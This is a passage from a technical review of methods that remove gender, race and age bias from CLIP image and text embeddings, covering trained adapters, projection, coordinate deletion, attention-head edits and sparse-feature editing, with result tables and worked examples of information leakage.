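For a 512-number embedding, R has 262,144 entries. The text embeddings do not change. The method assumes that u is the sum of a part that encodes the person's demographic group and a part that does not, so that R · u can reproduce the first part.

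To support this assumption, Seth and colleagues fitted a regression to 10,000 pairs of images, each with one image of a woman and one of a man. It used the difference between the two image embeddings to predict the difference between the text embeddings of "photo of a woman" and "photo of a man". The relative error on new pairs was below one in a million. However, the text difference is the same for every pair, so a regression with a constant term could predict it perfectly without using the images. The method's performance is better evidence for it than this experiment.

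Training has two stages, both on FairFace's 86,700 training images. In the first, Seth and colleagues train a small neural network to predict race, age and gender from the original embeddings. They then freeze this attribute classifier and train R to minimise

loss = |u′ − u| + C − 0.0001 × E

- |u′ − u| is the distance between the corrected embedding and the original. Keeping it small preserves CLIP's other abilities.
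- E is the attribute classifier's error on u′, measured by cross-entropy and added up over the three attributes. The minus sign means that training raises the error.
- C is the classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any group, also added up over the three attributes. Training lowers it.

### Why raising the error is not enough

Training with E alone could make the classifier confidently wrong. Suppose a photograph shows a woman and the classifier initially gives "woman" a probability of 95%. The table shows the error and confidence terms for gender before training and after two possible corrections.

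| Probability of "woman" | Error term | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (before) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.99 |

The error term is highest when the classifier assigns a 99% probability to the woman being a man. If the classifier is this wrong about every image, the corrected embeddings reveal gender as clearly as the original ones did, because anyone can recover it by reversing the classifier's answers. Seth and colleagues report that training with the error term alone did flip labels in this way. The confidence term rules this out because it is lowest when the classifier assigns 50% to each gender.

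Given the weights, the confidence term also seems to have most of the effect on the loss. Going from 50% to 1% raises the error term by 3.92, which lowers the loss by only 0.0004, while the confidence term rises by 0.49.

### Skew on FairFace

Seth and colleagues tested DeAR on FairFace's validation images with 16 positive and 16 negative captions. The table gives MaxSkew for all matches above a similarity threshold of 0.1 and for the 1,000 most similar images.

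| Attribute | Captions | All matches, CLIP | All matches, DeAR | Top 1,000, CLIP | Top 1,000, DeAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Positive | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Age | Negative | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Gender | Positive | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Gender | Negative | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The two versions of the skew measure differ most for gender with negative captions, where skew hardly changed among all matches but fell by more than half in the top 1,000. The top-1,000 version is more relevant to image search, because users look mainly at the first results. Race skew in the top 1,000 fell from 0.55 to 0.40 for positive captions and from 0.84 to 0.62 for negative ones, so much of it remained.

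DeAR sometimes moved the bias to a different group. On FLAVA, another image-text model, race skew among all matches for positive captions rose from 0.31 to 0.37, and the most favoured group changed from Middle Eastern to East Asian people. Seth and colleagues attribute this partly to excessive optimisation and suggest giving the race error a smaller weight.

The exact values deserve some caution because, according to an appendix, the skew scores for CLIP and FLAVA used different settings from those for two other models. Removing the inconsistency changed the baseline but not the trend. *CABIN* (Pang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also supports the trend. In its comparison, which used a ViT-B/32 encoder and its own version of the measure, DeAR reduced FairFace skew from 0.40 to 0.22 for gender, from 0.50 to 0.35 for race and from 0.44 to 0.33 for age.

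### Correcting the text instead of the image

A year before DeAR, Berg and colleagues reduced skew without changing the image embeddings. They put two learned tokens, which are vectors that take the place of words, in front of every text query. An adversary is trained to predict a person's gender from the similarities between the person's image and ten texts, such as "a photo of a smart person", and the tokens are trained to make it fail. The two alternate every ten batches, so the adversary, unlike DeAR's attribute classifier, keeps learning and can respond when the tokens change. A second loss keeps ordinary photographs close to their captions.

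The tokens reduced gender skew on FairFace from 0.233 to 0.113 with a ViT-B/16 encoder. They also reduced the share of white people whom CLIP put in a crime-related class from 26.9% to 14.9%, and the share of Middle Eastern people from 8.8% to 4.5%. Non-human labels became slightly more common for some groups but stayed below 1%.

Gender skew became much worse when Berg and colleagues trained more of the model against the adversary without the caption loss. Whether they trained the final projection layers, the text encoder's last layers or the last layers of both encoders, skew rose to between 0.64 and 0.69, close to the maximum, so almost all the top results were of one gender. This may be the same flipping that DeAR's confidence term prevents, since Berg and colleagues' loss also rewards the model when the adversary is confidently wrong.

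The learned tokens do not work equally well for every query. Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SANER*, tested them on FairFace with three kinds of text:

| Texts | CLIP | Learned tokens | SANER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.229 | 0.123 | 0.089 |
| Occupations | 0.337 | 0.299 | 0.145 |
| Activities | 0.195 | 0.200 | 0.077 |

Berg and colleagues had trained the tokens on ten adjectives. Skew fell by almost half for adjectives, by about a tenth for occupations and not at all for activities. Hirota and colleagues had expected this and had argued that ten concepts are too few for a correction meant to work on every query.

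SANER trains a small network on text embeddings, using ordinary captions and no demographic labels. It rewrites "a woman is eating salad" as "a person is eating salad", and trains the network to place the neutral sentence at equal distances from the "woman" and "man" versions. It is designed not to alter texts that name a gender. The SANER paper criticises DeAR for removing gender from every image of a person, even though the person's gender may be plainly visible and a later task may need it.

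A developer with a frozen image encoder can use text corrections like these only if the classifier uses prompts, so they can't help with a linear probe.

### Measuring dependence without an adversary

FairerCLIP, the method of Dehdashtian and colleagues, replaces the adversary with a formula for how strongly the corrected embedding depends on gender. If z is the corrected image embedding, y the class and g the gender, the image part of the objective is to maximise

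D(z, y) − τ × D(z, g)

where τ sets how much removing gender matters compared with keeping the class. The text embeddings get the same treatment, and a further term keeps images and texts aligned. The dependence measure is

D(z, g) = Σ_j Σ_β Cov(z_j, β(g))²

where z_j is one entry of z and β runs over a set of functions of g. With this measure, the best image correction for a given text correction is the solution of an eigenvalue problem, and vice versa. FairerCLIP therefore alternates between two exact solutions instead of training by small steps. On CelebA, training took 222 seconds, compared with 20,602 for the contrastive adapter.

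The first term requires a class for every image, so FairerCLIP is fitted to a particular set of classes rather than to every later task. Without true labels, it can use CLIP's zero-shot predictions for both class and gender. It then updates the class predictions during training but keeps the initial gender predictions, because later embeddings contain less information about gender.

FairerCLIP's most impressive result is on recognising high cheekbones in CelebA, a task where gender is real evidence about the class. All the classifiers below used true labels for training.

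| Classifier | ResNet-50, opportunity gap | ResNet-50, average | ViT-L/14, opportunity gap | ViT-L/14, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 19.0 | 84.8 | 14.0 | 84.8 |
| Probe, images repeated | 4.1 | 83.6 | 6.6 | 84.1 |
| Contrastive adapter | 1.0 | 84.2 | 6.3 | 83.6 |
| FairerCLIP | 0.02 | 83.4 | 0.005 | 83.8 |

FairerCLIP nearly closed the gap in recognition rates and lost only 1.0 to 1.4 points of average accuracy compared with the ordinary probe. The 0.005-point gap is partly luck, because a single different prediction would change it by more than that. FairerCLIP's advantage also depends on the task. When classifying blond hair with ResNet-50 and true labels, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.5%, while a linear probe trained on repeated images reached 89.9%.

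### Correcting both sides with one module

Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, argue that correcting only images or only texts pulls the two apart and makes CLIP less accurate. They found that the two sides have different biases. In their association tests, CLIP's image embeddings linked gender with career, while its text embeddings linked gender with science. Their method trains one module B that estimates the biased part of either kind of embedding, and subtracts it from both:

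u′ = u − B(u) and t′ = t − B(t)

Training uses labelled faces, each paired with a text such as "a photo of a female person" and a counterfactual text with "male" instead. One loss uses a random one of the two texts and requires its corrected embedding to match images as the original text did. The module can do this for both texts only if the gender word no longer affects the match. The other loss requires the parts removed from the image and the text to have similar patterns of similarity to a large set of recent examples.

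With a ViT-B/16 encoder, FairFace skew fell from 0.218 to 0.080 for gender and from 0.528 to 0.353 for race, but only from 0.657 to 0.608 for age. Both losses contributed to the gender and race reductions. Without the alignment loss, gender skew was 0.095 and race skew was 0.492. Without the counterfactual loss, gender skew was 0.167 and race skew was 0.540, slightly worse than the 0.528 of uncorrected CLIP.

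Those results come from using a separate module for each attribute. Zhang and colleagues also trained a single module for all three, which worked less well. Age bias, measured by NDKL, fell from 0.433 to 0.294 with the age module but only to 0.425 with the shared one.

### Training without demographic labels

Labelled face datasets are scarce, and an adapter trained on cropped faces may not suit other photographs. CABIN avoids these datasets by learning gender directions from text. Pang, Qiao and colleagues trained a small network, the mapper, on 10 million image-text pairs from LAION-400M to turn a text embedding into the embedding of a matching image. They then put pairs of texts such as "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse" through the mapper. They take the difference between the two outputs as a gender direction and remove it from each image's embedding by projection.

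They present the method as a causal adjustment. After the projection, it is supposed to make a prediction for each demographic group and average these predictions, weighted by each group's share of the test data:

P(y) = Σ_a P(y | u′, a) × P(a)

However, the published formulas calculate the prediction for group a from the corrected image and the task's texts, neither of which depends on a. The predictions are therefore identical for all groups, and averaging them has no effect, so the method's entire effect comes from the projection. The weights in the average would also require demographic labels for the test set, or at least an estimate of each group's share.

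For gender with ViT-B/32, CABIN had less skew than DeAR on FACET but more on FairFace, which DeAR was trained on. On FACET, skew was 0.35 for CLIP, 0.18 for DeAR and 0.13 for CABIN. On FairFace, it was 0.22 for DeAR and 0.25 for CABIN.

Jang, Jung and Wang (2025), in *Target Bias Is All You Need*, also take their information about gender from text. They had the language model GPT-3.5 write 72 gendered words, such as "king" and "stepdaughter", and 20 openings, such as "portrait of", then combined them into short descriptions. Their method, ZSDebias, uses three small adapters, including one for the biased part of an image embedding and one for the neutral part. A loss based on centred kernel alignment, which compares the patterns of similarity within two sets of embeddings, ties the biased part to the gendered descriptions.

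The abstract of "Target Bias Is All You Need" describes the training images as a generic dataset without labels. According to the paper's supplementary material, the gender version was trained on 10,137 portraits from UTKFace, 10,000 from another face dataset and 5,858 photographs from FACET. The method needs no labels, but more than three-quarters of the images used for gender were face portraits.

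With ResNet-50, ZSDebias raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 32.1% to 50.0% but lowered average accuracy from 92.3% to 72.5%. In a separate test, apparently on CelebA hair colour, weighting the alignment loss 100 times as heavily raised worst-group accuracy from 70.2% to 78.5%.

### Comparing the designs

| Method | What it trains | Labels for training | Main fairness result |
|---|---|---|---|
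| Learned tokens | Two text tokens | Gender of faces | FairFace gender skew, 0.233 to 0.113 |
| DeAR | One matrix for images | Race, gender and age of faces | FairFace gender skew in the top 1,000, 0.29 to 0.17 (positive captions) |
| FairerCLIP | Kernel functions for images and texts | Class and gender, true or predicted by CLIP | Cheekbones opportunity gap, 0.005 points |
| Joint correction | One module for images and texts | Gender, race or age of faces | FairFace gender skew, 0.218 to 0.080 |
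| CABIN | A text-to-image mapper | None | FACET gender skew, 0.35 to 0.13 |
| ZSDebias | Three adapters for images | None | Waterbirds worst group, 32.1% to 50.0% |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, even where the dataset is the same. For an uncorrected ViT-B/32 encoder, gender skew among the top FairFace results is 0.138 in Zhang and colleagues, 0.185 in Berg and colleagues, 0.206 in Dehdashtian and colleagues, and 0.48 in Pang, Qiao and colleagues. Different captions probably explain much of this variation, and the last group also describes its measure differently. The variation is larger than most of the improvements in the table.

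Comparisons within one paper are safer but not always independent. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* reports baseline figures for the joint correction that exactly match Zhang and colleagues', so it probably reuses their results.

### Effects on attributes outside the training

An adapter trained on gender may also reduce or increase racial bias. Berg and colleagues found that tokens trained only on gender, without the caption loss, reduced race skew on FairFace from 0.549 by about 40%. They found this encouraging because gender labels are more common than race labels.

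*Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) examined words that CLIP associated strongly with men of every race. A version of the model corrected for gender associated these words much less with Southeast Asian people of both genders, and much more with white people. Certain words can become more tied to one race even when average skew over many texts falls. A developer who corrects gender should therefore measure race as well, preferably for combinations of the two.

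### A new classifier may still find the attribute

DeAR trains its correction against one frozen attribute classifier. If that classifier fails on the corrected embeddings, the information about gender may be gone, or it may remain in a form this classifier doesn't detect. Telling these apart requires training new classifiers on the corrected embeddings, as Parikh and colleagues did for tabular data and chest X-rays. Seth and colleagues do not report such a test for DeAR.

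DeAR's formula gives a strong reason to expect that a new classifier would succeed. CLIP's image encoder ends in a plain matrix multiplication, so in this case the whole correction is linear:

u′ = M · u, where M = I − R

If M has an inverse, the correction loses no information, because multiplying u′ by the inverse gives back u. A linear classifier does not even need to calculate the inverse. For any weights w that predict gender from u, there are weights w′ that give exactly the same scores on u′:

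w′ · u′ = w · u whenever Mᵀ · w′ = w

M is invertible unless R maps some nonzero vector exactly to itself, in which case the subtraction leaves zero. Ordinary training rarely produces such an exact match, and the loss term that keeps u′ close to u makes it less likely.

For example, suppose one coordinate of the embedding is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the frozen classifier multiplies it by 4 and converts the result to a probability that the person is a woman. For a woman, that probability is 98%. If the adapter shrinks her coordinate to 0.02, the probability falls to 52%, and the adapter scores very well on both the error and confidence terms. But a new classifier can get back to 98% by multiplying the coordinate by 200 instead of 4.

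Shrinking the coordinate still helps a zero-shot classifier because its prompts do not adjust to the new scale. This may be why DeAR reduces skew. A linear probe trained after the correction can adjust by using larger weights, so DeAR gives it much weaker protection. It may give some, because a shrunken coordinate is harder to use when large weights are penalized or training images are scarce. The size of this effect would have to be measured.

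Seth and colleagues give other evidence that DeAR removes the attributes. In two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, the groups overlap more after the correction, though they may still be easy to separate in the full 512 dimensions. Maps of which pixels matter for "doctor" shift from the face and hair to the stethoscope. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of objects, animals and people, CLIP's error rate for the class "man" rose from 45% to 71%. DeAR did not train against that prompt, so the correction affects more than the one attribute classifier. But the prompt is fixed too, so the result does not show what a new classifier could learn.

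DeAR's appendix reports an experiment closer to the missing test, in which Seth and colleagues let the attribute classifier keep learning while they trained R. Skew for positive captions was higher than with uncorrected CLIP, at 0.23 compared with 0.10 for age and 0.39 compared with 0.16 for race. They explain that the training did not converge, even with other settings. That failure would be expected if the classifier can adjust to counter each change to R, but adversarial training often fails to converge for other reasons.

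Even an adversary that is updated throughout training does not guarantee that demographic information is removed. Elazar and Goldberg trained text encoders until the adversary predicted the writers' demographic attributes no better than chance, but a new classifier trained on the finished embeddings still predicted them better than chance.

The type of new classifier also matters. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tested several methods for removing gender from word embeddings. New linear classifiers could hardly predict gender afterwards, but non-linear ones still could with all the earlier methods. Non-linear classifiers recovered the least gender information after the study's own method, which trains against them. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found a similar difference in uncorrected embeddings. Nearest-neighbour classifiers predicted patients'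 race little better than chance for almost all the models, and linear probes failed for some, but a small neural network could still predict it. A retest with only a linear probe could therefore miss a good deal of the remaining demographic information.

Berg and colleagues chose their method partly because of this problem. They say they did not pursue corrections to embeddings because Gonen and Goldberg had found that supposedly neutral words kept their gender bias in their distances from one another. Berg and colleagues' adversary receives only an image's similarities to a few texts, and they expect even a small network to detect any reasonable relationship in so few numbers. This reasoning is sensible for the texts used in training, but it does not extend to other texts or to the image embeddings, where leakage is unchanged.

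Dehdashtian and colleagues answer that their measure, D, covers all linear and non-linear relationships, and that a value of zero means independence. But with two genders, D can be zero even when z reveals gender. Any function β of a two-valued attribute can only assign one number to all women and one to all men, so each covariance is zero whenever the two groups have the same average. Suppose one entry of z is 1 for half the women, −1 for the other half and 0 for all men. Both averages are zero, so D is zero, but anyone can tell the women from the men by checking whether the entry is 0. FairerCLIP is more flexible than DeAR because it can use non-linear functions to produce z, but D still misses this kind of difference.

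Zhang and colleagues show that the part their module subtracts forms clear clusters by gender, race and age, so that part does contain the attributes. The remainder may still contain them too, because an embedding can encode the same attribute in several places.

CABIN has one advantage over DeAR because its projection has no inverse, so a later classifier cannot recover whatever was in the deleted directions. Pang, Qiao and colleagues therefore describe the resulting embeddings as approximately independent of the attributes, but that holds only if the mapper found every direction in which CLIP encodes them.

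## Correcting embeddings without training an adapter

CABIN trains a network to find gender directions, then corrects embeddings by simple subtraction. Other methods find the directions with a few text prompts or simple classifiers, or edit parts of the encoder directly. These methods usually need less compute than a trained adapter, and some permanently delete information that DeAR's matrix would only shrink.

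### How projection works

Let g be a direction of length 1 that separates two groups. Projection removes the part of an embedding that lies along g:

u′ = u − (u · g) g

With several directions at right angles to one another, it subtracts one such term for each.

Suppose embeddings have three coordinates and the gender direction is g = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Two photographs of nurses have these embeddings:

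- woman: (0.36, 0.48, 0.8)
- man: (−0.36, −0.48, 0.8)

The woman's image embedding has a component along g of 0.36 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the man's has a component of −0.6. Subtracting these components leaves (0, 0, 0.8) for both images, so no later classifier can tell them apart. If the "nurse" prompt has the embedding (0.168, 0.224, 0.96), its cosine similarity was 0.936 with the woman's image and 0.600 with the man's before the subtraction, and is 0.96 with both afterward.

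Projecting the prompt instead gives (0, 0, 0.96), which has a cosine of 0.80 with each of the original images. Either edit closes the zero-shot gap, but only the image edit can help a linear probe.

The result also depends on estimating the direction accurately. If the estimate is (0.8, 0.6, 0), about 16 degrees off, projection leaves roughly (−0.10, 0.13, 0.8) for the woman and (0.10, −0.13, 0.8) for the man. The difference between their "nurse" cosines shrinks from 0.336 to 0.03, but a new linear probe can still separate the two embeddings perfectly.

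### Directions from text prompts

In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) take the bias directions from CLIP's text encoder. They embed prompts that describe the protected attribute, such as "a photo of a male", and project the resulting directions out of the class prompt embeddings. This requires no images or labels. On CelebA, each hair-colour class prompt was closer to one gender. One had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the male prompts and 0.78 with the female ones, while the other had 0.77 and 0.85.

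Plain projection is crude because it also deletes meaning that the male and female prompts share, such as "photo" and "person". *SEM* (Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage on prompts for 100 professions. After projection, prompts such as "a photo of a female doctor" had an average cosine similarity of only 0.415 with the matching unedited prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor".

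Chuang and colleagues improve the projection with pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they name, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". If P₀ is the plain projection and z_i and z_j are the embeddings of a pair, they choose the matrix P that minimises

|P − P₀|² + (λ/n) Σ |P z_i − P z_j|²

where the sum runs over n pairs. The problem has an exact solution:

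P = P₀ (I + (λ/n) Σ (z_i − z_j)(z_i − z_j)ᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse shrinks embeddings along the differences within pairs. For example, if λ is 1,000, the value used for classification, and there is a single pair whose embeddings are 0.3 apart, the inverse divides the component along their difference by 1 + 1,000 × 0.3², or 91. Lian and colleagues also give an exact solution for a compromise between fairness and similarity to the original embedding.

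The next table shows the effect on classifying blond hair in CelebA. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Class prompts | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.9 / 82.3 | 72.8 / 87.6 |
| Projection | 61.4 / 86.4 | 71.1 / 87.0 |
| Calibrated projection | 82.2 / 84.4 | 76.1 / 86.2 |

The large drop with ResNet-50 may not be real. Chuang and colleagues report the same figures, 61.4 and 86.4, for Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, so one pair may be a copying error. Plain projection did not help with ViT-L/14 either. Guimard and colleagues found that it changed worst-group accuracy on CelebA by half a point or less with two other encoders. Calibration raised worst-group accuracy with both encoders in the table.

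Results for image search are less consistent. In Chuang and colleagues' tests on FairFace, calibrated projection halved gender skew with ViT-B/32, from 0.206 to 0.102, but hardly changed it with ViT-L/14 (0.206 to 0.200). Guimard and colleagues used other queries and found that calibrated projection raised gender skew from 0.346 to 0.596 with ViT-B/16 and lowered it from 0.326 to 0.206 with a high-resolution ViT-L/14. Prompts that work for one encoder may therefore not work for another.

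Directions can also come from images. In *Wring Out the Bias*, Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) averaged the image embeddings of each group and found that these directions reduced the targeted bias more than text directions did. However, this method needs some images with demographic labels.

### Deleting coordinates

CLIP-clip and SFID (Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing) look for individual coordinates that reveal the attribute. CLIP-clip ranks coordinates by mutual information, a measure of how much a coordinate's value reduces uncertainty about the attribute, and deletes the highest-ranked ones. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* used a version that deletes 60. SFID works as follows:

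1. Train a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to predict the attribute from the embedding.
2. Select the 100 coordinates that matter most to the forest's predictions.
3. Average those coordinates over the images for which the forest is least confident.
4. Put these averages in place of the selected coordinates in every new embedding.

Since every image gets the same replacement values, the selected coordinates no longer carry any information, but the others still can. In the nurse example, the second coordinate differs most between the woman and the man. Setting it to zero gives (0.36, 0, 0.8) and (−0.36, 0, 0.8), which are still easy to separate. If a gender direction were spread evenly over 512 coordinates, deleting 100 of them would leave 90% of its length. The most informative coordinates also differ between datasets, so coordinates selected on one dataset may work less well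 on another.

### Repeated linear classifiers

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* proposes Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD) as an alternative. It uses iterative null-space projection (INLP), a method from language research, to find directions that need not line up with single coordinates:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute.
2. Project all embeddings away from the classifier's weight vectors.
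3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat.

SPD then averages the embeddings of images whose group is hard to predict, and adds that average's component along the deleted directions to every embedding. This step keeps the embeddings close to their usual region of the space. It cannot restore the differences between groups, because it adds the same vector to every embedding.

SPD trains these classifiers and a random forest on demographic labels, although the paper calls it training-free. It does not train the encoder or an adapter. For ViT-B/32 images, finding the directions took 37 seconds, and the forest took another 310 seconds.

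To test leakage, the study trained new linear probes on corrected FairFace embeddings. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent. Chance is 50% for gender, about 14% for the seven races and 11% for the nine age groups.

| Correction | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| SFID for gender | 94.0 | 71.3 | 59.9 |
| SPD for gender, r = 1 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| SPD for gender, r = 5 | 67.7 | 71.5 | 60.1 |
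| SPD for gender, r = 10 | 59.3 | 71.5 | 59.8 |
| SPD for race, r = 5 | 94.7 | 27.5 | 59.9 |
| SPD for race, r = 10 | 68.3 | 19.1 | 47.5 |
| SPD for age, r = 5 | 94.0 | 69.6 | 30.0 |
| SPD for age, r = 10 | 55.5 | 30.8 | 29.6 |

SFID replaced a fifth of the coordinates and lowered gender accuracy by only 0.6 points, while five removal steps of SPD (r = 5) lowered it by 27 points. This is strong evidence that gender is spread across many coordinates but concentrated in a fairly small number of directions.

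### Why one direction is too few and ten can be too many

Removing one classifier's direction does not remove all the linear information, because the classifier gives most weight to the coordinates that best separate the groups. Suppose two coordinates each average 1 for women and −1 for men, with independent, normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is 1 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (4, 1) and is right 87% of the time. After projecting away (4, 1), the group averages still differ along (−1, 4), and a new classifier is right about 65% of the time. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, so removing the linear information takes more steps.

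Later steps can also remove information about other attributes. Once the strong evidence for race is gone, a new race classifier has to use weaker evidence, some of which may also help to predict gender or age. Ten steps for race lowered gender accuracy from 94.7% to 68.3%, and ten steps for age lowered race accuracy from 71.4% to 30.8%, but ten steps for gender left race and age accuracy almost unchanged.

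The number of directions removed at each step may explain part of this contrast. A linear classifier for seven races has seven weight vectors, and the equations in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* allow each step to delete all of them. Ten steps could then delete far more directions for race or age than for gender. But the paper also describes r as the number of individual directions, so it is unclear how many the experiment removed.

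The study's other evidence that the attributes are entangled is the overlap between SFID's coordinates for them. Among the 100 most informative coordinates for each attribute, age and gender share 31, gender and race share 37, and age and race share 20. Two random sets of 100 would share 19.5 on average, so the overlap between age and race is about what chance would produce. But ten steps of removing directions for either age or race damaged the other, while ten steps for gender didn't damage race, even though gender and race overlap the most. The overlaps help explain why replacing coordinates is imprecise, but they don't predict the damage from removing directions.

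### What linear removal guarantees

If Π is the projection matrix, any linear classifier with weights w gives the score

w · (Πu) = (Πw) · u

Once directions are deleted from the embeddings, the component of a linear classifier's weight vector w along those directions has no effect on its output, so retraining the classifier can't recover the information they held. As with CABIN's projection, non-linear classifiers can't recover it from those directions either.

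The remaining directions may still reveal the attribute. INLP can continue until a new linear classifier predicts the attribute no better than chance, after which other linear probes should also fail on similar images. SPD usually stops after five steps to preserve other information, and at that point a linear probe could still predict gender with 67.7% accuracy.

Even removing all linear information about gender would not stop every non-linear classifier from predicting it. Suppose two of the remaining coordinates are each 1 or −1 equally often for both genders, but their signs always match for women and always differ for men. Logistic regression gives both coordinates a weight of zero and everyone a 50% chance of being a woman. A small neural network can learn to compare the signs and classify everyone correctly. The leakage test on FairFace used only linear probes, so it can't rule out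 that a non-linear classifier could recover gender, as has already happened with word embeddings.

### Effects on biases that nobody targeted

Gerych and colleagues argue that projection can amplify other biases. Projecting a text embedding v makes it shorter, and cosine similarity divides by its length. Its associations with anything at right angles to the deleted directions therefore grow by a factor of

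|v| / |v − Pv|

where Pv is the deleted part. In the nurse example, the prompt's length falls from 1 to 0.96, so these associations grow by about 4%. Their alternative, WRING, replaces the deleted part with a vector of the same length that is equally similar to every group:

v′ = v − Pv + |Pv| w

Here w is a unit vector in the subspace of the targeted attribute. The result has the same length as v, which prevents the amplification.

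The amplification does not change the order of image search results, because it multiplies all the cosines for a query by the same constant. In zero-shot classification, it could change labels if the factor differs between class prompts. In Gerych and colleagues' experiments, projection changed untargeted biases more than WRING did, but their measure uses the absolute size of the change, so it counts improvements as well as harm.

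They also measured worst-group accuracy on CelebA after correcting for gender, then checked groups defined by other attributes.

| Method | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| Projection | 78.9 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 84.6 |
| WRING | 80.6 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| FairerCLIP | 84.8 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 84.2 |

FairerCLIP, which is trained, helped most on gender but did the most damage elsewhere. WRING was slightly better than projection on three attributes and slightly worse on skin tone.

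### Edits inside the encoder

Each attention head in a vision transformer combines information from different patches of the image. The image's embedding is approximately a sum of contributions from these heads and from other layers, so researchers can edit a single head's contribution without changing the rest.

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) examined the 384 attention heads of a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B. They compared each head's average output for 42 FACET occupations with text prompts for demographic groups and occupations. They then replaced the output of each of four heads associated with gender with its average over all images, so these heads no longer responded to the individual image.

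The bias measure, Cramér's V, is 0 if predicted occupation is unrelated to gender among people with the same true occupation, and 1 if the association is as strong as possible. Cramér's V fell from 0.381 to 0.362, while accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.7%. Removing four random heads from the same layers left the average at 0.381.

The overall reduction is only 5%, but some occupations changed much more. CLIP labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses before the edit and 55.3% after it, and the share it correctly labelled as doctors rose from 13.4% to 29.6%. One head in the final layer accounted for most of this change. But accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points, because the same signal had helped CLIP recognise them. Yasser and colleagues therefore recommend using the edit to diagnose bias rather than to correct it.

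The 5% figure may also be optimistic. The thresholds for selecting heads were chosen from 2,400 combinations because they gave the lowest Cramér's V on the same images used to report the result. The random heads were not chosen through a similar search. The drop is more than nine times the standard deviation across the random sets, so selection probably doesn't explain all of it, but a test on new images would be more convincing. For age, removing three heads lowered Cramér's V only from 0.224 to 0.222.

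*Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* (ECIR 2026) does propose editing heads to correct bias. It takes the heads that encode demographic information and either replaces their activations with those of a demographic prototype or sets them to zero. It edits them only at the token from which the encoder computes the final image embedding. The paper reports significantly less gender and ethnicity bias in retrieval and zero-shot classification, with no loss of performance. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) also studies individual heads, and points to objects such as a stethoscope as useful evidence for recognising a male nurse.

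Editing attention heads requires access to the encoder's internals, so a developer who receives only embeddings can't do it. The edited encoder also needs a separate leakage test, because the hundreds of unchanged heads may still encode gender.

### Editing sparse features

Sparse embedding modulation (SEM), the method of Guimard and colleagues, first uses a sparse autoencoder to convert a text embedding into 16,384 features, most of which are zero for any one text. The autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild embeddings from a small number of active features, in the hope that each feature has a narrower meaning than a single coordinate of the embedding. Training it on 8.5 million captions takes about an hour and a half on one graphics processor and requires no demographic labels.

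SEM gives each feature a content score, based on how strongly the query activates it compared with 328 neutral prompts, and a bias score, based on how specifically it responds to prompts about one group. It then changes the feature's value h to

h′ = m h + (1 − m) h₀, where m = (1 + content − bias)²

and h₀ is the feature's median value over the neutral prompts. A feature with a content score of 0.2 and a bias score of 0.9 has m = 0.09, so it keeps 9% of its original value and takes the rest from the neutral median. If the content score is higher than the bias score, m exceeds 1 and the edit amplifies the feature. Finally, the autoencoder converts the features back into an embedding.

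On CelebA, SEM raised worst-group accuracy from 61.2% to 70.9% with ViT-B/16 and from 78.0% to 82.4% with the high-resolution ViT-L/14. Plain projection gave 60.9% and 78.5%. With the larger encoder, however, projection reduced gender skew on FairFace from 0.326 to 0.164, while SEM reduced it only to 0.298.

The sparse features only partly separate gender from occupation. In a test in the supplement to *SEM*, a probe predicted the gender named in a text using only a profession classifier's scores. The probe was 92.3% accurate when the classifier used ViT-B/16 embeddings and 80.0% accurate when it used the sparse features.

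*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) trains sparse autoencoders on face images or captions to find features that respond to social attributes. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines features from an autoencoder's encoder with projection, and reports the best results among test-time methods on CelebA and FairFace.

### Edits compared with trained adapters

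Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, compare several edits and trained methods on CelebA hair colour, using ViT-L/14. Their method finds the hair with a segmentation model and alters the rest of the image until that part is equally similar to every class prompt. It then puts the original hair back and classifies the new image. The method requires no knowledge of which attribute causes the bias.

| Method | Trained on CelebA | Worst group | Average |
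|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No | 72.8 | 87.6 |
| Projection of prompts | No | 71.1 | 87.0 |
| Calibrated projection | No | 76.1 | 86.2 |
| SegDebias | No | 81.6 | 85.1 |
| Linear probe, images repeated | Yes | 83.7 | 91.2 |
| Contrastive adapter | Yes | 84.6 | 90.4 |
| FairerCLIP | Yes | 86.1 | 88.0 |

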